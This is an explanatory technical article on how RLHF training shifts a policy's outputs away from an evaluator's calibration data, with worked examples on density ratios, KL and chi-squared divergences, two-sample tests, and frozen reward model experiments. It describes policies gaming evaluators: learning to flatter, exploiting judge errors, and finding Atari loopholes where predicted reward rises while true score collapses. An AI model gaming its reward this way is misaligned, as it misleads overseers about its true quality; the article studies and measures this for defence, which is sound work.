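# Covariate shift between a policy's outputs and a calibration set, and when to recalibrate the evaluator

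## Policies, evaluators and covariate shift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further towards answers that people value, which requires a way to score answers. The ideal score, the true reward, is often too expensive to collect throughout a training run. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a brief.

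Developers therefore collect a limited number of expert judgements, or labels, and use them to build a cheap evaluator. This may be a reward model (a network trained to output a number) or a judge (a language model asked for a verdict). The labelled answers used to build the evaluator are its calibration set, and they usually come from the base policy, which is the model before optimisation. Training against the evaluator produces a target policy, and the evaluator then has to score answers that may differ greatly from those in the calibration set.

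### From labelled answers to scores

The usual labels for a reward model are comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard loss from an older model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each answer has a positive strength p, and the annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives

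P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for the network weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores two points below.

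The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves it unchanged. A raw reward of 3.1 therefore has no fixed meaning on the experts' scale. Judges do give verdicts on a stated scale, but Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn against treating it as the scale of the labels; without calibration, a higher judge score can even go with a lower true reward. Estimating the true reward from either kind of score requires a second fit that maps scores to labels.

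### What training does to the policy

Training against an evaluator usually has two terms. One rewards a high score, and the other penalises distance from the base policy. Write π for the base policy, r for the evaluator's score and μ for any candidate policy. For a given prompt, the objective is to maximise

(average of r under μ) − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, taken over answers from μ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the policies are identical. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure. (Conventions differ: Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put β in front of the penalty, so theirs is the reciprocal of this one.)

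This problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

π_r(a) = π(a) · exp(β r(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(a) · exp(β r(a)) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Dandapanthula and colleagues include a short proof. Substitute the definition of π_r into the objective and it becomes (1/β) log Z − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on μ. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only at μ = π_r.

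So the ideal result of training is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. If we split the score into the true reward h and an error e, so that r = h + e, the multiplier becomes exp(βh) · exp(βe), up to the constant Z. Overrating an answer by half a point therefore raises its probability by the same factor as a true improvement of half a point.

A stylised case in the same paper shows how badly this can go even when the evaluator looked accurate. The base policy nearly always gives a good answer, with true reward 0 and score 0. With a small probability it gives one of several bad answers, with true reward −1, which the evaluator mistakenly scores above the good one. If that probability is 1% and the mistaken score is +1, the evaluator's mean squared error on the base policy's answers is only 0.04, and a modest random sample might contain no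 bad answers at all. At β = 5 the tilt raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 60%. The average score rises from 0.01 to 0.60 while the true reward falls from −0.01 to −0.60, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. At β = 10 bad answers make up more than 99% of the output.

Real training runs only approximate the tilt, which Dandapanthula and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption. Lambert also notes in *Lecture 10* that best practices for the penalty differ where a program can verify the reward. I still expect the movement to be in the same direction, since any method that raises the average score must move probability towards higher-scoring answers.

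### Covariate shift, and when it does harm

The data behind an evaluator have three ingredients. Prompts x arrive with some frequency, a policy answers them with answers a, and people attach labels y:

p(x, a, y) = p(x) · π(a | x) · p(y | x, a).

Training replaces π with π_r and leaves the other two factors alone. The inputs to the evaluator change in frequency, while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, after a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. (Here the evaluator's own scores, and through them the old labels, help to determine the new inputs, a complication known as feedback covariate shift.)

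Shimodaira's central result is that such a shift need not matter. As Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data still finds the best model for the new inputs if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. At any single input, the expected log loss is lowest at the true parameters, because every other setting adds a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best on average, however often each input occurs.

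That argument fails when no parameter setting is right everywhere, because the best fit then depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose the quality of an answer is 2L − L², where L is its length in thousands of words, and the evaluator can only fit a straight line. Quality peaks at a thousand words and falls back to zero at two thousand. On answers spread evenly between zero and a thousand words, the best line is L + 1/6, which rewards length. More labels from the same range would not change it. A policy trained on that line drifts towards long answers, and the evaluator gives a two-thousand-word answer a score of 2.17 when its quality is zero.

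Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimisation as an effect of covariate shift. Given unlimited labels on the base policy's answers, a reward model converges to the parameters that best fit those answers. Later in training, different parameters generally fit the current policy's answers best. The two sets of parameters typically coincide only at the first step, so the reward model stays wrong after that, however large its calibration set.

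Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large networks. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, whereas Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. Gogolashvili and colleagues found that the classical distinction between well-specified and misspecified models also holds for flexible models. Extra capacity helps by bringing the model closer to the truth, but where a gap remains, the fit still depends on the input distribution. A Bradley-Terry model of any size gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a group of annotators who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

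Even a correctly specified model needs enough labels of the right kind. Ge and colleagues prove that, once the sample is large enough, the model's excess loss on the new inputs shrinks roughly as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n, where n is the number of labels. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new input distributions, and they measure how much information an input provides about each parameter. No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. For example, take a linear model with two uncorrelated features, accuracy and flattery, that have equal variance in the target policy's answers. Suppose accuracy has the same variance in the calibration set, but flattery has only a hundredth of it. The trace is then 1 + 100 = 101, compared with 2 when there is no shift, so the same precision takes about fifty times as many labels.

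### New prompts, new answers, new wishes

Each of the three factors can change, and people often describe all three changes as "distribution shift".

A change in p(x) means new prompts, such as when a model built to summarise forum posts starts receiving news articles. A change in π(a | x) means new kinds of answers to the same prompts, which training produces. Both are covariate shift, but they need not hurt an evaluator equally. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one reward model on English summaries and then translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. It picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% with translated prompts and 65.7% with translated answers. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 14.5% in English, fell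 to 10.8% with translated prompts and rose to 20.0% with translated answers.

Translation is a crude substitute for what training does to a policy, and this evidence comes from a single small model from 2023. The tolerance for new prompts is also less reassuring than it looks. When the same researchers scrambled the prompts completely, accuracy fell less than they had expected, which suggests that the model made little use of the prompt. Their result for lightly scrambled answers is more worrying for a policy in training. Accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model was most overconfident on answers only moderately far from its data.

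*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) comes closer to the real case. It shifts the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. For the answer shift, it uses new answers from a Llama-3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and from another after further rounds of preference training, all labelled by GPT-4. The paper compares a separate reward model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on comparisons and treats its probabilities as implicit scores. The separate reward model did better under both shifts, so the evaluator's design matters as well as the size of the shift.

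A change in p(y | x, a) is not covariate shift, and reweighting old labels cannot correct it. Suppose a hospital adopts a new documentation standard, and physicians start rejecting notes they would have approved last year. The same prompt and answer now get a different label, so the old labels are out of date. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, lists this as concept shift.

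Whether a new preference counts as concept shift depends on whether it is in the evaluator's input. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, states the preference in the prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which calls for a terse, formal answer, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, which calls for a chatty one. Because the evaluator receives different prompts, the difference in preference is not concept shift. Stating the preference is only a partial remedy, however, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, chose correctly in only 70% of the benchmark's comparisons.

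### Why the same score can mean less

An evaluator that takes in the whole answer faces covariate shift when the policy changes. Someone who keeps only its score faces something that looks like concept shift. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the formula behind this for any compressed input. Applied to a score s, it is

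p(y | s) = average of p(y | x, a) over the prompts and answers that score s, weighted by how often each occurs.

The weights depend on the policy. Suppose that sound answers scoring 0.8 have an average true reward of 0.82, and that flattering answers scoring 0.8 have an average of 0.42. If 95% of the base policy's answers at that score are sound and the rest are flattering, their average true reward is 0.80, and the evaluator looks perfectly calibrated. If the target policy has learned to flatter and only half of its answers at that score are sound, the average falls to 0.62. The drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of answers, since the experts would still give each answer the same reward.

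Tasche proves that, to rule this out, the compressed input must be statistically sufficient, which here means that the rest of the answer carries no further information about the label once the score is known. Few judges are likely to meet that condition. Landesberg and Narayan allow for this problem in their account of judge scores, where the relation between score and label may differ between policies even though the policy doesn't affect the label of a given answer. One of their remedies is to let the map from scores to labels also depend on the answer's length, which restores some of the information the score left out.

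### Recalibrating and refitting

Recalibrating means fitting the map from scores to labels again without changing the evaluator. Refitting means retraining the evaluator, which changes its scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues count rewriting a judge's rubric as recalibration, but a new rubric can reorder answers, so here it belongs with refitting.

Recalibrating takes little effort and corrects the quality level that each score stands for. In the flattery example, labels on a sample of the target policy's answers would show that a score of 0.8 now stands for 0.62, so that policy's average quality could be reported correctly. Sound and flattering answers would still share a score, so recalibrating would not separate them. The map from old scores to new ones is usually monotone, meaning that it never decreases, so it cannot put a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. If higher scores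 have come to mean worse answers, the best monotone map is flat, which gives every answer the same score and leaves training without a signal. If training resumes on the recalibrated score, the policy changes again and the new map goes out of date.

For new answers, recalibrating can correct a measurement of one fixed policy, but an evaluator that will guide further training needs refitting. Refitting also has limits when the model is misspecified. Refitting the straight line from the length example on answers between one and two thousand words flips its slope from +1 to −1, which would push the policy towards empty answers. Fitting it on both ranges together gives a slope of zero. More labels would not fix this, because the evaluator lacks a term for squared length.

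When the prompts are new, recalibrating is enough if the evaluator still ranks answers correctly and only the level of its scores has shifted. This can easily happen with the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. If the ranking is also wrong, the evaluator needs refitting on labelled answers to the new prompts. When what people want has changed, new labels are needed whether the evaluator is recalibrated or refitted. Recalibrating on them is enough if the experts have only become stricter and still order answers as before. If they now prefer different answers, the evaluator needs refitting, and the old comparisons that contradict the new preferences must be removed from its training data.

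## Measuring how far a policy has moved from the calibration data

Before deciding whether to recalibrate or refit, a developer will usually want to know how far the target policy has moved from the calibration data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this drift. Measuring the distance takes no new labels, because it only requires comparing how often different answers occur under the target policy and in the calibration set.

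Take a deliberately simple case in which every answer is plain, long or flattering.

| Kind of answer | Share in calibration set (q) | Share under target policy (p) | Density ratio (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Long | 0.19 | 0.50 | 2.63 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |

The density ratio, or importance weight, lets us use calibration data to estimate averages under the target policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that the average of any quantity under the target policy equals its average over the calibration distribution after multiplying each value by its ratio. Here, each labelled flattering answer gets a weight of twenty and each labelled plain answer gets a weight of three-eighths.

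### Five summaries of the ratios

The largest density ratio is the easiest measure to interpret. A value of 20 means that some kind of answer is twenty times as common under the target policy as in the calibration set. Prinster and colleagues note that a cap on this ratio also caps the KL divergence, here at ln 20, or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). But a single rare kind of answer can determine the ratio. If the calibration source never produced flattering answers, the ratio would be infinite even if the target policy rarely flattered.

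KL divergence averages the log ratios over the target policy's answers:

KL = 0.30 · ln 0.375 + 0.50 · ln 2.63 + 0.20 · ln 20 = 0.79 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over the calibration set instead gives 0.57 nats, and that version stays finite even if the target policy produces an answer the calibration source never did. A check on an evaluator should average over the target policy's answers, because those are what the evaluator now has to score.

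The chi-squared divergence squares the ratios instead of taking their logarithms. It is the sum of p²/q, minus one:

χ² = 0.30²/0.80 + 0.50²/0.19 + 0.20²/0.01 − 1 = 0.11 + 1.32 + 4.00 − 1 = 4.43.

Flattering answers make up a fifth of the target policy's output but supply most of this total. The chi-squared divergence is also the variance of the ratios over the calibration distribution, which ties it to the effective sample size. Landesberg and Narayan calculate the effective sample size from the weights w with the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw². It gives n if all n weights are equal, and k if k weights are equal and the rest are zero. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that for large samples it is about n / (1 + χ²). In the example, 1 + χ² is 5.43, so 1,000 labelled answers reweighted to resemble the target policy have an effective sample size of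 about 184. Agapiou and colleagues also prove that, for any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the reweighted average is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. With 1,000 labels, the root-mean-square error in the example is therefore at most 0.15.

There is some disagreement about whether reweighting needs as much data as χ² suggests. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that a variance-based criterion often calls for far more samples than good performance requires. They prove that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when the log ratio stays close to its average. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a corresponding effective sample size of n / exp(KL), which is 45% of n in the example.

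The value of exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ², but *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the gap between them has no limit, because averaging logarithms reduces the influence of rare, large ratios. Suppose a kind of answer occurs once in a million calibration answers and once in a hundred under the target policy, while the relative frequencies of all other answers stay the same. KL is then only 0.08 nats, but the effective sample size based on χ² falls to 1% of n. A policy that has found a flaw in its evaluator may well look like this early on, so χ² is the safer guide here, even if it is too pessimistic for other purposes. A high effective sample size based on χ² still doesn't prove good overlap. Landesberg and Narayan supplement it with a check called target-typicality coverage, after reweighting failed in their tests despite high effective sample sizes.

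The Bhattacharyya affinity adds up the square roots of p · q. It is one for identical distributions and zero for distributions with nothing in common:

√(0.30 · 0.80) + √(0.50 · 0.19) + √(0.20 · 0.01) = 0.49 + 0.31 + 0.04 = 0.84.

The affinity is symmetric in the two distributions and always finite, so it is convenient for a dashboard. Landesberg and Narayan compute it on the judge's scores and require at least 0.85 before relying on reweighted estimates; they regard anything below 0.5 as a severe mismatch. But the affinity can change very little when the calibration set has no examples of a kind of answer the policy produces. If long answers replaced the last flattering answers in the calibration set, the affinity would fall only from 0.84 to 0.81, while KL, χ² and the largest ratio would all become infinite.

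### Equal distance, unequal error

Suppose the judge's scores are right on average for plain and long answers but 0.5 too high for flattering ones. Flattering answers make up 1% of the calibration distribution, so the judge's mean error there is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Under the target policy they make up 20%, and the mean error rises to 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

A long-winded policy whose shares of plain, long and flattering answers are 0.222, 0.768 and 0.01 has moved just as far in KL as the flattering policy. Its mean error is still 0.005, because all of the movement went into long answers, which the judge scores correctly.

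| Measure | Flattering policy | Long-winded policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.43 | 2.18 |
| Effective sample size | 18% of n | 31% of n |
| Largest density ratio | 20 | 4.0 |
| Bhattacharyya affinity | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Judge's mean error | 0.10 | 0.005 |

No formula that uses only the two sets of shares can always rank the policies correctly by the judge's mean error. Chi-squared and the largest ratio correctly put the flattering policy further from the calibration data, while the affinity puts it closer. But if the judge overrated long answers by 0.5 instead, the long-winded policy would have the larger mean error, 0.38 against 0.25, and every distance in the table would stay the same. Chi-squared and the largest ratio would then rank the two policies in the wrong order.

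A distance can still limit how bad things could be. It follows from the reweighting identity that the average size of the error under the target policy is at most the largest density ratio times its average size on the calibration distribution. For the flattering policy the limit is 20 × 0.005 = 0.10, which is what actually happens. For the long-winded policy it is 4.0 × 0.005 = 0.02. So a small ratio, together with an evaluator that is accurate on the calibration distribution, is good evidence that the scores are still sound on average. A large ratio leaves the matter open. (The argument also depends on knowing the error on the calibration distribution accurately, which is hard if the mistakes are as rare as they are here.)

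Real data also show that a smaller measured shift can do more harm. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 27 slices of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. They then tested each model on prompts from another slice, with GPT-4o judging its responses against those of an "oracle" model trained on prompts like the test ones. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which is computed by clustering text embeddings and comparing how often each cluster occurs in the two collections. The score is near one for similar collections, and random splits of the data scored 0.96. Prompts from a later period scored 0.54 on average and prompts from a different group of users scored 0.61, so the change of users was a slightly smaller shift by this measure. Yet the models lost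 to the oracle in 44% of comparisons after a change of period and 88% after a change of users.

These were changes in prompts, and the losses were those of the models answering them, so the result applies to evaluators only by analogy. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because both models in the tests across time had trained on prompts from the same early months, which probably made them more alike. Within those tests, distance did track harm, as MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise with a longer lag. This suggests that a divergence is more useful for following one kind of shift over time than for comparing different kinds.

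How much harm a shift does also depends on the evaluator. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, trained for 100 steps on a judge's estimated probability that its answers were correct. All 25,600 answers sampled in each run were checked against an answer key. With the paper's own reward, the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, even though the answers kept changing and none had been used to calibrate the reward. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074 for this reward, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional way of reading a probability from a judge with the same underlying model.

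A large divergence therefore shows where labels are missing. Finding out whether the evaluator is wrong there takes labels from there.

### What length does

Real answers are hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and small changes at each token add up. Suppose the base policy chooses between two words with equal probability at every position, and training shifts the odds to about 57 to 43. Few readers would notice the shift, but the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per token, which adds up to about 5 nats over 500 tokens if the drift is independent from one token to the next.

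The effective sample size suffers much more, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent positions where KL adds, as Agapiou and colleagues show. For a small shift χ² is about twice the KL, so each token contributes a factor of about 1.02. Over 500 tokens,

1.02⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 20,000,

and the effective sample size is about 1/20,000 of n. A calibration set of 10,000 answers would be worth half an answer.

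The criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis is less demanding and requires exp(5), or about 150, answers. But this figure is the middle of a range whose width depends on how much the log ratio varies between answers. The standard deviation here is about 3 nats, so the range runs from about 7 answers to about 3,000. Whichever criterion is used, reweighting old labels soon becomes hopeless for long answers.

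Agapiou and colleagues stress that the collapse comes from every coordinate drifting alike, rather than from length itself, and that extra coordinates do little damage if the later ones drift less. A policy that has only learned to open with a compliment, and then continues like the base policy, is no further away after 500 tokens than after 50. The KL also includes changes that cannot matter to any sensible evaluator. Replacing "big" with "large" throughout increases it, just as a new habit of inventing references does.

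### Estimating KL from log-probabilities

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so in practice it has to come from samples. If the calibration answers came from a model whose probabilities are available, the usual method is Monte Carlo: draw answers from the target policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. If they came from several such models, the calibration probability is the average of theirs, weighted by how many answers each supplied. (For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, there is a formula instead.)

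The Monte Carlo average is unbiased but noisy. In the three-kind example, a plain answer contributes −0.98 and a flattering one 3.00, so a small sample of only plain answers would give a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative. The standard deviation for a single answer is 1.39, nearly twice the true value.

In 2020, John Schulman proposed a popular remedy, adding q/p − 1 to each log ratio. This term averages to zero under the target policy, so it does not bias the estimate. It also makes every contribution positive or zero. In the example, plain answers now contribute 0.69, long ones 0.35 and flattering ones 2.05. The average is still 0.79, and the standard deviation falls to 0.65.

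Schulman's estimator can be very inaccurate with real models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the divergence between a GPT-2 model of film reviews and the same model after training to write positive ones. Using 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, they estimated the KL at 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, plain Monte Carlo had a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's estimator had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged only 6.28. The errors came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but very rare under the trained one. When one did appear in the sample, q/p, the ratio of its probability under the original model to that under the trained model, was extremely large.

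Amini and colleagues recommend another correction, called Rao-Blackwellization. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but plain Monte Carlo uses only the probability of the sampled token. Their estimator still samples answers from the target policy, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions and adds up the results. Each term is an exact divergence, so the total cannot be negative. They prove that the estimator's variance is never higher than that of plain Monte Carlo, and in the experiment the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. Plain Monte Carlo would need about twice as many samples to match that. The estimator requires little extra computation because the models have already computed the necessary probabilities.

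Effective sample size is harder to estimate than KL because it depends on answers that a small calibration set is likely to lack. In the example, a set of 50 labelled answers has a 60% chance of containing no flattering ones. A typical set without any has 40 plain answers and 10 long ones, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 46% when the true figure is 18%. The one clue is that the weights average 0.83 in this set, when they should average one over the calibration distribution. With so few answers, though, chance could easily explain the shortfall. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn more generally against judging a reweighted estimate by the variance of its own sample.

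The log-probabilities can also be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan included a clone of the policy that had produced their logged answers. Its density ratios should all have been one, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but they computed 26%. If the errors were roughly normal, a standard deviation of 1.2 nats per answer would be enough to cause this, which is a small error for a log-probability summed over hundreds of tokens. Comparing a model with itself is an easy way to find out how much of an apparent shift is numerical noise.

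### When there are only samples

Often the calibration answers came from people, or from models that are no longer available, so the probability of each answer under its source is unknown. The comparison then has to use only the text of the calibration answers and the policy's outputs.

One approach, maximum mean discrepancy, turns each text into a list of features and measures the distance between the average features of the two piles. In practice it works through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate of the squared discrepancy:

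average similarity within pile 1 + average similarity within pile 2 − 2 × average similarity between the piles.

Suppose the kernel is one when two answers are of the same kind and zero otherwise. Two random calibration answers match 67.6% of the time, two random answers from the target policy match 38.0% of the time, and a random calibration answer matches a random target-policy answer 33.7% of the time. The squared discrepancy is 0.676 + 0.380 − 2 × 0.337 = 0.38, and its square root is 0.62. One can check whether a value like this could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing it each time.

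The discrepancy for the long-winded policy is 0.82, so with this kernel the harmless policy is further from the calibration data than the harmful one. A change of 19 percentage points has the same effect on the discrepancy whether a kind of answer started at 1% or 50%, so the discrepancy doesn't reflect how few labels that kind of answer had to begin with.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) show how sensitive such a test can be. They tested whether companies selling access to Llama models were serving the published versions, and found that 11 of 31 services were not. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected changes to a Llama-3 8B model in more than half of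 trials after only 42 steps of gentle fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

That sensitivity suits an auditor, who wants to know whether anything has changed. Reinforcement learning is bound to change something, so the size of the discrepancy matters more than its statistical significance in deciding when to relabel.

The other common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the policy's outputs from the calibration texts. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method, which labels each text by its source, shuffles the texts, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m) for m held-out texts. With 200 held-out texts, accuracy above about 56% is significant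 at the 5% level.

In the example, the best possible classifier assigns plain answers to the calibration set and all others to the target policy, and it is right 75% of the time. A test on 20 held-out answers would detect this difference in about three out of four trials, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. But accuracy is a poor way to detect rare behaviour. If the target policy does something entirely new in 1% of its answers and otherwise stays the same, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and detecting the change in 80% of trials would take about 60,000 held-out answers.

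The classifier's individual predictions are more useful here than its accuracy. A perfect classifier would give a flattering answer a 95.2% chance of coming from the target policy, and those odds of 20 to 1 match the answer's density ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) states the general rule that the density ratio equals the odds times a known constant. The constant corrects for unequal sample sizes, so with 1,000 calibration answers and 5,000 new ones it is 0.2. A classifier can therefore supply the weights for every measure in this section without access to either model's probabilities. The estimates are least reliable when the ratio is large, which is also when they matter most. Predicting 98% instead of 95.2%, for example, changes the ratio from 20 to 49. Still, the answers that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target policy are good candidates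 for labelling, even if their estimated ratios are inaccurate.

The number of samples also limits how large a divergence anyone can establish. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method that works for all distributions can guarantee, from n samples of the calibration distribution, that the KL is larger than about ln n, even if the target policy's probabilities are completely known. Suppose each calibration answer had a 1/n chance of coming from the target policy. The ratio of target to calibration density could then not exceed n, so the KL could be at most ln n. Yet more than a third of samples of size n would contain none of these answers, and would look just like samples from a calibration distribution without them. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the corresponding result when both distributions are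 available only as samples. With 1,000 answers the ceiling is 6.9 nats, barely enough for the film-review model, so sample-based estimates cannot reliably distinguish a policy that has moved 10 nats from one that has moved 50.

### The choice of features

Every sample-based test compares features of the text and can detect only changes in those features. The most obvious choice is the judge's own score, which is already available and has only one dimension, but it can miss part of the shift that makes the judge's errors harmful. Suppose the judge overrates flattering answers and gives them the same scores as long ones. Measured by score, the calibration set is then 80% low and 20% high, and the flattering policy is 30% low and 70% high. The KL drops from 0.79 to 0.58, the effective sample size rises from 18% to 39%, and the affinity rises from 0.84 to 0.86, just enough to pass the threshold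 of 0.85.

Features from inside a reward model retain more information. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses its reward model InfoRM's internal representation of each answer. It measures how far each of the trained policy's answers lies from the distribution of the initial policy's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlated features. If the representations are roughly normally distributed, about 1% of answers should lie beyond the 1% cut-off by chance, and a much larger share is a sign of reward hacking. The method can check individual answers without probabilities from either policy, but it works only if the exploit looks unusual in the representation. A reward model that cannot distinguish flattery from helpfulness may not represent flattery as unusual.

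General-purpose text embeddings do not depend on the evaluator's judgments. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) used one from Qwen, a family of open models, to test for differences between collections of text. With 1,500 samples of oncology notes, the tests found a real difference in 83% of trials and raised a false alarm in about 6%. The paper warns that distinct texts can have the same embedding, so some differences may go undetected however many samples there are. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, can also miss differences. Seegmiller and Preum found it close to its value for random splits even where performance had dropped sharply, perhaps because the models had been pretrained on so much varied text.

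Using the whole text avoids such losses but can include irrelevant differences. If the target policy begins every answer with "Certainly!" and the calibration answers never do, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly and the density ratios become useless, even though the greeting may have no effect on the judge's accuracy. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* calls this information overload and proposes computing the weights only on features that explain the judge's errors.

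That is the right target in principle. In the three-kind example, one feature, whether an answer is flattering, would perfectly separate the two policies by harm. Its average rises by 0.19 for the flattering policy and doesn't change for the long-winded one, and 0.19 × 0.5 is exactly the increase in the judge's mean error. But discovering that flattery is the feature that matters requires labels on flattering answers, and a calibration set of 1,000 contains about ten of them. If the base policy never used the exploit, the set contains no examples of it, and a developer has to get the first labels from the target policy's outputs.

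## Optimising against a frozen reward model

The first evidence of what happens without labels from the target policy came from simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a reward model on their choices. An agent learned to maximise the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. In one test the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, when the agent was still untrained. (A program that knew the true score stood in for the people here, and it normally supplied 700 labels per run for the robots and 5,500 for the games.)

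Agents trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many misses but few points won. Christiano and colleagues concluded that labelling has to continue during training.

Freezing a reward model can fail even when the model was fitted on a skilled agent's play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained an agent and a reward model together, with 6,800 labels spread over the run, then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though they had a finished reward model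 from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

In most games, these reward models had matched the true score reasonably well for the agents they were trained with. The new agents presumably explored differently and found loopholes that the first agents had never shown the labeller. When agent and reward model trained together, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in the true score, but found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure and study it in tabular and continuous-control tasks.

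### A gold reward model in place of people

These experiments did not establish how far a policy can be optimised against a frozen reward model before the model becomes unreliable. Measuring this requires the true reward at many points in training, which is very expensive if people have to supply it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised a policy against each one. Because the gold model is cheap to run, they could use it to score the policy's answers at every stage.

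They optimised either by best-of-n sampling from the base policy or by reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. They measured the policy's movement as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy.

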